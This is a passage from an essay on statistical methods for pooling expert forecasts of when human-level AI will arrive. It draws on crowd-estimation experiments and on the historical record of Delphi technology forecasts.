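The years Fᵢ⁻¹(p) are *quantiles*, so another name for the horizontal method is quantile averaging.

Averaging the years and averaging the probabilities can give quite different results. Taylor and Meng illustrate this with two bell curves of equal width, which we can rescale to years. One researcher's distribution centres on 2035 and another's on 2065, each with a standard deviation of 10 years. Averaging the years gives a single bell curve centred on 2050, with the same standard deviation. Averaging the probabilities also gives a mean of 2050, but the distribution has two humps, one around each researcher's date. Each researcher puts about 14% on the decade from 2045 to 2055, and so does the average of their probabilities, but the average of their years puts 38% on it.

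The horizontal mean has a more basic problem in AI surveys, because people can name dates as late as they like but none earlier than the present. Adamczewski reports these raw answers from people in the 2023 survey who were asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance.

| | Median answer | Mean answer |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 20 years | 1,310 years |
| FAOL | 70 years | 784,000 years |

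An average of the years would therefore put the 50% date for HLMI in the year 3333, even though 85% of those respondents named a date within 50 years. Roughly 850 people answered that version of the question, so a single answer of about a million years could produce that mean. Answers of "never" are worse because they produce curves with flat parts, and Taylor and Meng point out that horizontal averaging doesn't work on those.

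In a vertical average of 850 people's forecasts, by contrast, one person can move the pooled probability for any year by at most 1/850, or about 0.1 percentage points.

### Why the median gives one curve

The median still works when some forecasts are huge numbers or "never". With the median, the analyst also doesn't have to choose between vertical and horizontal pooling, because both give the same curve.

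The reason is easiest to see with an odd number of people whose curves rise without flat parts or jumps. The middle probability for 2040 is at least 30% exactly when more than half of the group give AI at least a 30% chance of arriving by 2040. Those are the people whose curves reach 30% in 2040 or earlier. So the middle probability for 2040 is at least 30% exactly when the middle of the group's 30% years is 2040 or earlier. The same reasoning works for any other year and probability, so the two medians give the same curve. Adamczewski suspected that this was a theorem but hadn't found a proof. Hora, Fransen and colleagues (2013) had already shown in *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* that it holds under certain conditions.

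With an even number of people there are two middle answers, and the median is usually their midpoint. A midpoint is an average, so it again matters whether probabilities or years are averaged. For the two researchers with dates around 2035 and 2065, the midpoint of their probabilities for 2040 is 35%, while a curve drawn through the midpoints of their years gives 16% by 2040. In a survey with 1,714 answers, the two middle ones are usually so close that the choice makes no noticeable difference.

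The median pool therefore reaches 50% at the median of the respondents' own median years. If each respondent names a median, someone who wants only that year doesn't need to fit or pool any curves. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, an open survey of predictions about AI, reports the median of the forecasters' medians. This method is simple and robust, but it discards everything the forecasters said about their uncertainty. The shortcut doesn't work for the mean pool, because the year in which that pool reaches 50% depends on the whole shape of everyone's curve.

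### Who is the median expert?

Survey reports often use the phrase "the median expert thinks", which is harmless for a single question, since with an odd number of answers at least one person gave the middle one. It is misleading for a whole curve, because the person in the middle can change from one year on the curve to the next. The table shows three hypothetical experts.

| | By 2035 | By 2050 | By 2080 |
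|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| Bob | 10% | 60% | 95% |
| Carol | 5% | 15% | 70% |
| Median pool | 10% | 30% | 70% |

The median pool takes its first value from Bob, its second from Alice and its third from Carol, so the last row matches none of their views. Alice thinks the machine will come either fairly soon or not for a very long time, Bob is confident it will come by 2080, and Carol thinks it is unlikely to come before 2050. A reader who pictured the "median expert" as a person would credit that person with a set of reasons that none of the three has. Adamczewski uses the phrase "median expert" in his suggested summary of the 2023 results, but he admits that it is a big simplification. No respondent directly answered a question about 2048 or 2103, the two years he quotes.

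The same problem arises when a survey splits one forecast into two questions. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), AI experts first gave the probability that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. They then gave the year they would expect this to happen, if it did. The median answers were 80% and 2050. This format handles "never" well, because people who doubt that it will happen this century can say so without inventing a date.

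Suppose a survey asks experts how likely AI is to arrive this century, and how likely it is to arrive by 2050 if it does arrive this century. To get the group's median for 2050, an analyst has to multiply each expert's two answers and then take the median. Multiplying the medians of the two questions can give a different result. For example, if three experts answer the first question with 50%, 80% and 95%, and the second with 90%, 20% and 50%, their overall probabilities for 2050 are 45%, 16% and 47.5%, and the median is 45%. The medians of the two questions are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%.

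### How wide the pooled curve should be

A pooled curve can have a good median year and still be too narrow or too wide. Forecasters are *well calibrated* if events happen as often as their probabilities imply. For example, the true answer should fall inside their 80% ranges 80% of the time. Narrow ranges are more useful than wide ones, but only if they contain the true answer as often as they should.

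Averaging probabilities produces a wide curve because it counts disagreement between experts as uncertainty. Cooke (2022), in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, gives the formula

variance of the mean pool = average of the experts' variances + variance of the experts' means.

For the researchers who centre on 2035 and 2065, averaging their probabilities gives a variance of 10² + 15² = 325, so the standard deviation is 18 years. Averaging their years gives a standard deviation of 10 years, however far apart the two researchers are. If the second had centred on 2135, the result would be just as narrow, although a disagreement of a century should make anyone less confident.

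In *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013) proved that averaging experts' quantiles always gives a distribution with the same mean as averaging their probabilities, but with a lower variance. They then compared the two methods on economists' probability forecasts of growth and inflation from the Survey of Professional Forecasters. Averaging the quantiles did better, both when the average of the probabilities was overconfident and when it was underconfident.

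Cooke found the reverse in 49 studies in which 530 experts had assessed 580 quantities with known true values. For each study he tested whether the true values were compatible with the combined distributions. Averaged quantiles failed this test at the 5% level in 28 studies, and averaged probabilities failed in only two. But averaged quantiles were about twice as informative, by his measure of how concentrated a distribution is. His overall score, accuracy multiplied by informativeness, was almost equal for the two methods, averaging 0.15 for probabilities and 0.14 for quantiles. Cooke's results therefore favour averaging probabilities mainly for people who need ranges they can trust, such as anyone planning for an early or late arrival of HLMI.

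The individual experts' poor calibration helps explain why averaging probabilities did so well. Only 26% of Cooke's experts would have passed the same test on their own. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) shows that averaging probabilities tends to widen a distribution, which helps when the individual distributions are too narrow. If they are already about the right width, the average tends to be too wide.

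The results of pooling depend heavily on the experts, as a small calculation shows. Suppose two experts each report a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 years, and the analyst pools the curves. The experts' dates have a typical error of either 10 years, as they believe, or 20 years, and their errors have a correlation ρ. The table compares the typical error of the pooled curve's centre with the curve's typical standard deviation. The two should be about equal.

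| Each expert's typical error | ρ | Error of the pooled centre | Spread if averaging probabilities | Spread if averaging years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 0 | 7.1 years | 12.2 years | 10 years |
| 20 years | 0 | 14.1 years | 17.3 years | 10 years |
| 20 years | 0.6 | 17.9 years | 13.4 years | 10 years |

In the first row, the experts are well calibrated and independent, and both pooled curves are too wide, especially the one from averaging probabilities. In the second row, the experts are overconfident. Averaging the years preserves their overconfidence, while averaging the probabilities makes the curve slightly too wide. In the third row, their errors are also correlated, so they disagree too little given how wrong they are, and both methods give curves that are too narrow.

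Hora and colleagues found that the median pool is better calibrated than the mean pool when the experts are independent and well calibrated. If the experts' distributions also have the same basic shape and differ only in centre and width, the median pool is narrower too. AI researchers probably don't meet these conditions, since they see much of the same evidence and many gave 0% or 100% to events decades away. Adamczewski's median pools were consistently more concentrated than his mean pools, which makes overconfidence worse if the respondents are overconfident as individuals.

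Results in other fields are mixed too. Taylor and Meng cite studies of electricity prices in which averaging probabilities was more accurate, another in which averaging quantiles was, and a study of wave heights that found little difference. They suggest using past data to choose between the two methods, and they propose a compromise that averages along a slanted line, at the angle that would have scored best on earlier forecasts. This is possible for electricity prices because new prices come in all the time, but HLMI has no earlier arrivals to learn from, so analysts have to choose a pooling rule by judging how overconfident and how correlated the respondents are.

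### From 2047 and 2116 to 2073

Adamczewski's headline curve for the 2023 survey reaches 50% in 2073, whereas Grace and colleagues had published 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL. His two main changes were to combine the HLMI and FAOL answers into one group and to use the median pool instead of the mean pool. When he reran the published method for FAOL, he got 2110 instead of 2116. The table gives the year in which each curve reaches each of three probabilities.

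| | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, mean pool | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, mean pool | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions, median pool | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

Merging the two questions accounts for most of the move from 2047 to 2073. When Adamczewski applied his method to each question separately, he got median years very similar to the published ones, so the median pool alone would have left the HLMI date near 2047 and the FAOL date near 2116. The merged date had to fall between the two. More than twice as many people had answered the HLMI question as the FAOL question, so he resampled the FAOL answers to give both equal weight.

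The median pool mainly affects the later part of the curve. If he had merged the questions but kept the mean pool, the result would have been the average of the HLMI and FAOL curves, which would have reached 80% between 2110 and 2843. His actual curve reaches 80% in 2103, so merging alone can't explain it. In the mean pool, the sceptics' near-zero probabilities delay the 80% year by centuries, while the median pool gives sceptics no extra weight for being far from the middle.

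Adamczewski reports very low confidence that the median is an improvement here. He chose it mostly because it conveniently gives the same curve from probabilities and from years, and he considers the mean pool a reasonable option. He is moderately confident about merging the questions, partly because readers pick whichever date they like when a survey offers two. Among 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey, he found seven that gave a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six of them mentioned only HLMI, and one mentioned both.

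One objection to the 2073 date is that if respondents understood HLMI and FAOL as different events, the merged curve describes neither of them. Adamczewski replies that the published curves already mix answers to differently worded questions. People who received fixed probabilities gave HLMI a 50% chance within 17 years, and people who received fixed years gave it a 50% chance within 34 years. Grace and colleagues didn't know which wording was more accurate, so they combined the two with equal weight. That is a fair point about consistency, but both wordings used the same definition of HLMI, so it is easier to treat their answers as estimates of one date.

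The choice matters just as much for the December 2024 survey. An equal average of its HLMI and FAOL curves would reach 50% somewhere between the two dates that Portfolio reports, 2042 and 2098. The exact date depends on how steeply each curve rises between them.

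## Experiments with jars, weights and other checkable quantities

Nobody can yet check which way of pooling forecasts of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) works best, because HLMI hasn't arrived. When a crowd guesses the weight of an ox or the number of beans in a jar, experimenters know the right answer, so they can measure the crowd's error and see what makes it larger or smaller.

### Galton's ox

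Visitors to a livestock show in Plymouth paid sixpence each to guess what a fat ox would weigh after slaughter and dressing. The organisers lent Francis Galton the tickets on which the guesses were written. He discarded 13 as defective or illegible, ranked the other 787, and reported a median of 1,207 pounds. The true weight was 1,198 pounds.

Both of Galton's published figures were off by one pound. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, found in Galton's papers that the ox weighed 1,197 pounds and the median guess was 1,208, an error of 11 pounds. Galton's draft had the right median and the wrong weight, and he seems to have changed the wrong number when he tried to make them consistent. Three weeks after the article came out, he replied to a reader's letter with the mean of the guesses, which was 1,197 pounds, the ox's exact weight.

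Galton preferred the median because a majority of the entrants would reject any other guess as too high or too low. He also disliked the influence that a mean gives to cranks. In this contest, though, the extreme guesses made the mean more accurate. Wallis points out that dropping equal numbers of guesses from the top and the bottom moves the mean from 1,197 towards the median of 1,208, which makes it worse. A single contest can't show whether the mean or the median is better in general.

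The crowd's estimate was very accurate, but so were many of the individual guesses. Half of them lay between 1,162 and 1,236 pounds, so at least half the entrants were within about 3% of the truth. They had paid to compete for a prize, and some were butchers and farmers. Retellings can overstate the crowd's accuracy. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* credits Galton's median with beating every individual guess, but his worksheets show that one entrant guessed the weight exactly, at 1,197 pounds. The mean tied with that entrant and beat the other 786. Galton didn't separate the butchers' tickets from the rest, so we can't tell from his figures how the crowd would have done against a butcher picked in advance.

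### Treynor's beans and some less famous jars

Jack Treynor, a finance professor, published the best-known bean experiment in 1987. According to Mind Matters' *The Wisdom of Crowds* (2020), he showed 56 students a jar of 850 beans. Their average guess was 871, about 2.5% too high, and only one student's guess was closer.

Treynor then advised the students to allow for air space at the top of the jar and told them that its plastic wall was thinner than glass. Their new guesses averaged 979.2, which is 15% too high. By these figures the crowd's error grew about sixfold, though Novel Investor's *Jelly Beans and the Importance of Independent Thinking* gives a fourfold increase. The crowd did worse because all the students had received the same advice. Treynor wrote that his cautions, which he hadn't meant to be misleading, seemed to have caused "some shared error to creep into the estimates".

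Students who have not learned a "correct" method don't always make mostly independent errors, contrary to what Treynor concluded. *Prediction diversity and selective attention in the wisdom of crowds* (2020) reports an experiment in which 105 students independently guessed the number of candies in a jar that held 636. Their mean guess was 531, which was 17% too low but still closer than 70% of the individual guesses. The most common guess was about half the true number.

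The researchers also drew random samples of different sizes from the 105 guesses. Samples of five were the most likely to produce a very accurate average, and a single random guess was more likely to be very accurate than the average of 20 or more. Because of the shared error, the averages of large samples settle near 531, too far from 636 to be very accurate, while the averages of small samples vary enough that some land near 636 by luck. Someone who wanted to avoid large errors would still have reason to prefer a larger sample.

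Failures like this may be more common than the famous stories suggest, because a successful experiment makes a better story to publish. *Crowds* (2015) describes a class that tried to repeat Galton's result with a jar of M&Ms and missed badly, mostly because of one student's guess. *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* (2022) argues that much of the evidence for wise crowds is anecdotal.

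In an early laboratory study, described in *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026), Gordon (1924) had 200 people rank ten items by weight. The average person's ranking had a correlation of 0.41 with the true order, and the pooled ranking had a correlation of 0.94. However, a ranking can be right even when everyone's estimates share a bias, such as thinking that every item is 20% lighter than it is. Similarly, AI researchers could put milestones in the right order but predict each one ten years too late.

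### Skewed guesses and large numbers

Kao, Berdahl and colleagues (2018) directly measured the error that people share when they guess how many objects are in a jar, in *Counteracting estimation bias and social influence to improve the wisdom of crowds*. They showed each of 812 people one of five jars, which held between 54 and 27,852 objects, and offered a prize for the closest guess at each jar.

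The guesses roughly followed a log-normal distribution, meaning that their logarithms followed a bell curve. In such a crowd, most guesses are fairly low and a few are enormous. If a jar holds J objects, the logarithms of the guesses have a mean μ and a standard deviation σ of about

μ = 0.87 ln J + 0.68 and σ = 0.16 ln J − 0.30.

The median guess is then e^μ, and the mean guess is e^(μ + σ²/2). The table applies these formulas to the three largest jars.

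| Objects in the jar | Median guess | Mean guess |
|---|---|---|
| 659 | 560 (15% too low) | 735 (12% too high) |
| 5,897 | 3,800 (36% too low) | 6,800 (16% too high) |
| 27,852 | 14,500 (48% too low) | 35,500 (28% too high) |

The median falls further below the true count as the jar gets bigger, because 0.87 is less than 1. The spread of guesses also grows, and the long tail of high guesses pulls the mean above the true count. In the actual data, the median was too low for four of the five jars, and the mean was too high for four. Neither was consistently more accurate, and asking more people would not have removed either error.

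Since the errors follow a pattern, an analyst can try to correct them. If the median guess is 3,000, solving ln 3,000 = 0.87 ln J + 0.68 gives a corrected estimate of about 4,500. Kao and colleagues developed one correction for the median, another for the mean, and a third method that finds the J whose predicted distribution best matches all the guesses. They compared these with five standard averages, including the plain mean, the median and a trimmed mean. In simulations, each new method beat each standard average in 58% to 78% of runs. The results were somewhat weaker with samples of real guesses, where the corrected median and the third method still beat all five, but the corrected mean beat only three.

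The corrections require existing guesses about jars with known contents. With real data, the new methods needed about 200 such guesses to beat all the standard ones.

### A shared intuition

People in a crowd can also share a way of thinking about a question. Simmons, Nelson and colleagues (2011), in *Intuitive Biases in Choice versus Estimation*, had American football fans bet on games throughout a season. A bet on the favourite paid off only if that team won by more than a set number of points, called the spread. The researchers had set the spreads too high, which made the underdog the better bet. The fans picked favourites more often than underdogs, even when they knew the spreads were too high, and the bias grew as the season went on.

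When fans estimated the margin of victory instead, the bias disappeared and the crowd did better. The fans apparently knew enough to bet well, but the betting question led them to think mainly about who would win. The form of the question matters in AI surveys too, where people asked to name years expected HLMI sooner than people asked to give probabilities. Researchers could use the football scores to tell which question worked better, but they have no such check for HLMI.

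### What happens when people see each other's answers

Unlike Galton's entrants, who filled in their own tickets, AI researchers read one another's papers and talk about timelines. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) tested how such contact affects a crowd's estimates. They put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12 and asked each student six factual questions about Swiss geography, immigration and crime, five times each. Between answers, the students saw either nothing, the group's average, or everyone's answers. The researchers paid them for accuracy and gave them no incentive to agree.

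The first answers were even more lopsided than jar guesses. Switzerland has 184 people per square kilometre, but the students' median answer was 130 and their mean was 2,644. The mean was closer to the truth than individual first guesses in only 21.3% of cases. Lorenz and colleagues therefore used the geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the answers and converts the result back. When errors were measured in logarithms, the geometric mean was closer to the truth than individual guesses in 77.1% of cases, although it was too low on all six questions.

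When students saw other people's answers, the spread of the group's answers shrank a great deal, but the error of their combined answer hardly changed. By the diversity prediction theorem, the individual students must have become more accurate on average, so they did learn from each other. *Crowd control* mentions earlier research with the same result, in which people saw single answers picked at random from their group.

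"Undermine" is therefore a slightly strong word for the effect on the crowd's estimate, which improved a little. The harm is to anyone who relies on the group for advice. As the students' answers converged, the truth more often lay near the edge of their range or outside it, yet the students became more confident. A government consulting such a panel could easily mistake its close agreement for knowledge.

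Sharing guesses can also make the group's estimate less accurate. According to Novel Investor, the investor Joel Greenblatt had a class of ninth-graders write down how many jelly beans were in a jar, then answer again out loud, when they could change their guesses. The average of the written guesses was off by 5 beans, while the average of the spoken ones was about half the true number. This is only one class, but pupils who speak early can influence everyone who speaks after them.

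Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*, tested whether the accuracy of a group's estimates depends on who can influence whom. They asked online participants to estimate quantities such as the calories in food, and randomly assigned them to a decentralised network (where everyone was equally well connected), a centralised network (where one person had far more influence than the rest) or a control group. Exchanging estimates made the group estimates more accurate in the decentralised networks and less accurate in the centralised ones.

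They argue that the average improves because people with better answers tend to change them less. Suppose the true number is 600, and two people guess 550 and 250, an average of 400. After seeing that average, the first moves a fifth of the way towards it, to 520, and the second moves halfway, to 325. Their new average is 422.5, which is closer to the truth, although neither person knew whose guess was better. This works only if the more accurate people revise less, and they don't always. In a separate experiment, Kao and colleagues showed 602 people an invented average of earlier guesses. The 231 who ignored it were no more accurate than the others.

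### Small groups that debate

Navajas, Niella and colleagues let people exchange reasons as well as numbers in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (2017). At an event in Buenos Aires, 5,180 people had 20 seconds to answer each of eight general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. They then formed groups of five to discuss four of the questions, with one minute to agree on each answer. Finally, they answered all eight again on their own.

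The average of four group answers had 49% less error than the average of 1,400 people's first answers. Averaging 1,400 answers removes nearly all the random error, so most of what remained must have been shared. Four groups could beat that average by so much only if the debates had reduced the shared error. The researchers had discarded the most extreme answers beforehand, so a few absurd guesses can't explain the result. A second chance to think can't explain it either, because crowds improved by less than 3% on the questions they hadn't discussed.

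Answers within each group moved closer together, as in Zurich, but the groups moved further apart from each other, so it helped to sample from different groups. The average of five revised answers, each from a different group, beat the average of everyone's first answers. In the correlation formula, ρ was higher among people who had debated together, and combining answers from different groups brought it back down.

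Navajas and colleagues tried to reproduce the groups' answers with seven simple rules, such as taking the median or following the most confident member. The groups' actual answers were more accurate than those produced by any of the rules. In a follow-up with 100 students, participants rated "we shared arguments and reasoned together" 7.7 out of 10 on average as a description of how they had reached agreement. This suggests they were combining knowledge in a way that averaging can't, as specialists could if each knew about only the chip or the algorithm.

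### Why the results differ

The Zurich students could see numbers but couldn't ask where they came from, so a student who saw an answer of 5,000 couldn't tell whether whoever gave it knew something or had misplaced a zero. In Buenos Aires, somebody could explain that they had estimated a tower's height by multiplying its number of floors by about three metres, and the others could check the reasoning.

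The studies also combined people's answers differently. Lorenz and colleagues measured each group of 12 separately, so an error that spread through a group stayed in its answer. Navajas and colleagues averaged the answers of groups that hadn't heard each other. One or two group answers were no better than the independent first answers of 5 or 10 people, and the advantage appeared only with three or more groups. The Lorenz study was also small, with 24 sets of answers for each of its three conditions, so it could have missed a modest improvement.

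Sharing numbers without discussion did help in Becker and colleagues' decentralised networks, so the lack of discussion can't be the whole explanation. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) show that the shape of the first guesses also matters. They reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants, including the ones in Zurich and on Becker's networks. Decentralised influence gave more accurate results than centralised influence when a bell curve fitted the first guesses better than a log-normal curve, and less accurate results when the log-normal curve fitted better.

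Giving one person extra influence can improve a group's answer, even when nobody knows whether that person is any good. Suppose nine people guess 100, a tenth guesses 2,000, and the truth is 120. The mean is 290. If one person picked at random gets a third of the weight plus an equal share of the rest, there is a 90% chance that the person is one of the nine and the group's answer improves to 227. There is a 10% chance that it is the tenth person and the answer worsens to 860. The average miss is 170 with or without the extra weight.

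In this example, central influence makes a better answer more likely but doesn't reduce the expected error. In the theoretical part of their work, Almaatouq and colleagues count how often the centralised answer is closer, and they note that other measures of error can give different results. In their reanalysis, they treat any discussion as somewhat centralised, since talkative people have more influence, and Delphi panels, where experts revise written forecasts over several rounds, as relatively decentralised. An organiser who fears a few wild answers in a skewed set of guesses can take the median without giving anyone extra influence.

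### How an AI date differs from a jar

People guessing the contents of a jar can see the jar, but AI researchers can't see the machine whose arrival they are forecasting or the obstacles to building it. They can see current systems and the record of past progress. If they have useful knowledge about the near future, their forecasts of milestones a year or two away should be more accurate than a plain trend line. Researchers can test this, but a positive result would not show that the same knowledge is useful for events 20 years away.

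Guessing also doesn't change the number of beans in a jar, but a forecast could influence some of the investment, regulation and research decisions that affect when HLMI arrives. A government that reads an early median date might restrict AI development and so delay HLMI. Nobody can rerun history to measure this effect. Surveys can more easily test whether respondents have the same target in mind, and the gap of decades between the dates forecast for HLMI and for full automation of labour suggests that they may not.

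Because the beans in a jar can be counted, Kao and colleagues could use many old guesses to learn how to correct new ones. HLMI will arrive at most once, so there is no comparable record for correcting forecasts of its arrival. AI forecasts are lopsided in the same way as jar guesses, because a few people name very distant dates. The median bean guess is too low, but that comes from how people judge numbers of objects, and there is no reason to expect the median AI forecast to be too early as well.

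Forecasters could look for a different pattern by scoring their predictions of nearer milestones, but that pattern might not hold for HLMI. Even in the jar experiments, the median guess was 15% too low for 659 objects and 48% too low for 27,852, and Kao and colleagues declined to apply their formulas outside the range they had tested. Applying a correction learned from two-year forecasts to a date decades away would be a much larger extrapolation.

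Finally, bean guessers can answer without seeing each other's guesses. AI researchers have seen many of the same papers, arguments and earlier survey results, so their forecasts mostly lack this independence. Unlike the other features, independence can be studied without waiting for any milestone. A survey could show the previous median date to a random half of its respondents and compare the two halves' answers. If the answers from the half that saw the date were much closer together, that would show how strongly a published forecast shapes the next one, although it wouldn't show which half was more accurate.

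## The record of group forecasts for earlier technologies

Some forecasting panels deliberately show their members the group's median. In the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, experts answer a questionnaire separately and anonymously. The organisers summarise the answers, usually as a median and two quartiles (the values that cut off the lowest and highest quarters), send the summary to everyone, and ask the questions again. In the full version, people whose answers lie outside the quartiles give reasons, which the organisers pass on without names. After a few rounds, the median or mean of the latest answers becomes the group's forecast. Because members don't know who wrote what, they can ignore each other's status and change their minds without embarrassment.

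Delphi panels have put dates on new technologies since the early 1960s, and many of those dates have now passed.

### The RAND study of 1964

For *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, Gordon and Helmer (1964) ran six panels, on science, population, automation, space, war prevention and weapons. Of the roughly 150 people they approached, 82 answered at least one questionnaire, including 42 RAND staff or consultants. Each panel went through four rounds, about two months apart, and returned 14 or 15 questionnaires per round on average.

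The science panel began by naming 49 breakthroughs that the world needed and could achieve within 50 years. In the second round, each member spread their probability for each breakthrough over a series of periods. Gordon and Helmer then estimated the year by which each member's probability reached 50%, and reported the median and quartiles of those years.

Over successive rounds, the median date for the widespread use of drugs that change personality moved from 2050 to 2000 and then to 1983, as Gordon and Helmer reworded the item and passed on members' reasons. Some members also dropped out and others joined, so persuasion may not explain the whole shift. On questions the panels answered more than once, the range between the quartiles typically shrank to five-eighths of its original width.

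The final answers still varied widely. If the median date was x years ahead, the middle half of the answers ran on average from 2x/3 to 5x/3 years ahead. For a median of 30 years, that is a range of about 20 to 50 years. Individual members were also uncertain. The year by which they were 90% confident an event would happen was typically 1.8 times as far off as the year by which they gave it a 50% chance.

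The table compares four of the panels' final forecasts with what happened.

| Event | Median | Quartiles | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global satellite communication system | 1968 | 1967–1970 | 1969 |
| Controlled thermonuclear (fusion) power | 1986 | 1980–2000 | No power plant yet |
| Machine that scores above 150 on IQ tests | 1990 | 1984–2000 | Not before the 2020s |
| Commercial ballistic transport around the globe | 2000 | 1985–never | Not yet |

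The space panel got the satellite system almost exactly right. Its ranges were narrow for most events in the next 15 years, which Gordon and Helmer attribute to the space programme's firm timetable. The panels did much worse on inventions that nobody had scheduled. At the typical ratio of 1.8, panel members would have been 90% sure of fusion power by about 2004 and of the high-IQ machine by about 2011.

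The IQ question also shows that, as in the Zurich experiment, closer agreement can be a poor guide to accuracy. In the third round, the automation panel's median was 1995, with quartiles of 1985 and 2025. In the fourth, the median was 1990, with quartiles of 1984 and 2000. Language models learned to answer such tests in the 2020s, a decade that the third-round range reached and the final range missed by at least 20 years. Feedback may not be the only cause of the change, because the fourth questionnaire also made clear that the machine only had to answer printed questions in English.

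The population panel's forecast is one of the few that can be compared with a trend line. Its median was 4.3 billion people in 1984 and 5.1 billion in 2000, while the true figures were about 4.8 and 6.1 billion. Gordon and Helmer remark that the panel's whole quartile range lay below a simple extrapolation of past growth. Growth of 2% a year, roughly the rate at the time, would have taken the 1963 population of 3.1 billion to 4.7 billion in 1984 and 6.5 billion in 2000, so a trend line would have beaten the panel in both years. By 2025 it would have reached 10.6 billion, far above the actual population of about 8.2 billion. The panel was right that growth would slow, but it expected this too soon. It forecast roughly 8 billion people for 2100, and the world passed that number in 2022.

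### How later scorers graded the forecasts

A few hand-picked examples can't show how often forecasts are right. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, scored 435 forecasts from 16 documents, all looking at least ten years ahead. A forecast that named a single date counted as correct if it was off by no more than 30% of the time between the forecast and that date. For example, an event forecast in 1964 for 1984 had to happen between 1978 and 1990.

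By this rule, about 16% of 61 forecasts from Gordon and Helmer's study were correct. The next table compares the main forecasting methods, after Mullins removed 12 forecasts with errors of more than 23 years.

| Method | Forecasts | Came true on time | Came true at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trends | 78 | 49% | 67% |
| Qualitative trends | 36 | 42% | 69% |
| Models | 107 | 38% | 59% |
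| Scenarios | 128 | 31% | 50% |
| Expert panels | 58 | 17% | 33% |

The methods weren't applied to the same questions, so this is weaker evidence that trend lines beat crowds of experts than it looks. Nearly all the panel forecasts come from Gordon and Helmer. Half of the quantitative trend forecasts come from one United Nations document on urban and rural populations, which change slowly and have long records. A panel asked about city populations might have done well too, and it is hard to see what trend line anyone could have drawn for fusion power.

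Mullins also worked out how often a blind guess would succeed. Suppose an event is equally likely to happen in any of 59 years, and the guesser picks a date t years ahead, where t is anywhere from 1 to 36. The scoring rule accepts a window of 1 + 0.6t years, so the chance of success is (1 + 0.6t)/59, which averages about 21%. The panels' 17% is lower, though the difference could easily be chance. Mullins concludes that every method beats guessing, but this doesn't follow for the panels, because the statistical test only failed to show that they were worse. However, the benchmark overstates the guesser's chances because it assumes that every event happens within 59 years, and many of the panels' events have not happened.

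Leaving out events that haven't happened also distorts estimates of whether forecasts tend to be too early or too late. For the 19 panel forecasts that came true, the event came an average of 6.3 years earlier than forecast. This average makes the panels look too cautious because it excludes the 39 forecasts that hadn't come true, whose dates were too early. Mullins's broader finding, that long-term forecasts are as likely to be too early as too late, has the same weakness.

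The 16% may be too harsh for another reason. Gordon and Helmer combined their panels' results into sketches of the world in 1984 and 2000, and Mullins took at least some dates from these sketches instead of from the panels' medians. The science panel's median for general immunisation against bacteria and viruses was 1994, but Mullins scored it as a forecast for 2000. The sketch of 1984 includes a worldwide satellite relay system, which arrived in 1969. If that were scored as a forecast for 1984, it would be a miss, although the space panel's median was only a year off.

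### Forecasting whether and forecasting when

An earlier study by some of the same analysts was more favorable to experts. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) scored 300 technology forecasts and tested whether nine attributes affected accuracy. Only the forecasting method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect. Experts did best at predicting whether an event would happen, and quantitative methods did best at predicting when. Forecasts that missed were as likely to be too early as too late.

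In Mullins's data, experts had the worst record on whether an event would happen, with only a third of their forecasts coming true. Their timing was less bad, since 10 of the 19 events that happened came within the accepted window. The choice of questions may explain the conflict. Mullins looked only at forecasts of ten years or more, and Gordon and Helmer asked their science panel for breakthroughs, including discontinuous ones. Experts may be good at judging whether engineers will finish something already under way, but much worse at judging whether an idea for an invention will ever work. Forecasting high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) involves some of both, because current systems keep improving but nobody has yet built a machine that does every task.

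Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and about autonomous or robotic technologies were more accurate than others, though their data couldn't explain why. Albright's *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002) reports a similar pattern in 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had called very likely by the end of the twentieth century. A panel of technologists and futurists judged fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely, but about 80% of those in computing and communication. The steady fall in the cost of computing probably helped, because forecasters could rely on it. This is mildly encouraging for AI, but two people wrote the list, so it can't show that pooling helped. The panel that forecast the high-IQ machine was also forecasting computers, and its date was decades too early.

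### Does the Delphi procedure add anything?

Laboratory studies offer better evidence about Delphi itself, because researchers can give the same questions to groups that use different procedures. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, counted the published comparisons. Delphi groups beat ordinary meetings in five studies, lost in one and tied in one. They beat the plain average of answers from people who had no contact in 12 studies, lost in two and tied in two.

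The improvement between rounds may not come from the feedback. Rowe and Wright cite experiments by Boje and Murnighan (1982) and by Parenté and colleagues (1984) in which some groups saw feedback between rounds and others answered again without it. Feedback made no useful difference or made the estimates worse. Most such experiments gave people only a mean or median, with no arguments. When Rowe and Wright themselves compared the two kinds of feedback, people who saw reasons changed their forecasts less often than people who saw averages, but their changes were more likely to be improvements. This agrees with the results of the debates in Buenos Aires.

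Knowledge of the subject also seems to matter. Rowe and Wright describe a study by Jolson and Rossow (1971) with one panel from a computing company and another from the navy. Over successive rounds, each panel became more accurate on questions in its own field and less accurate on questions outside it. A group that knows little about a subject may move towards its own inaccurate average.

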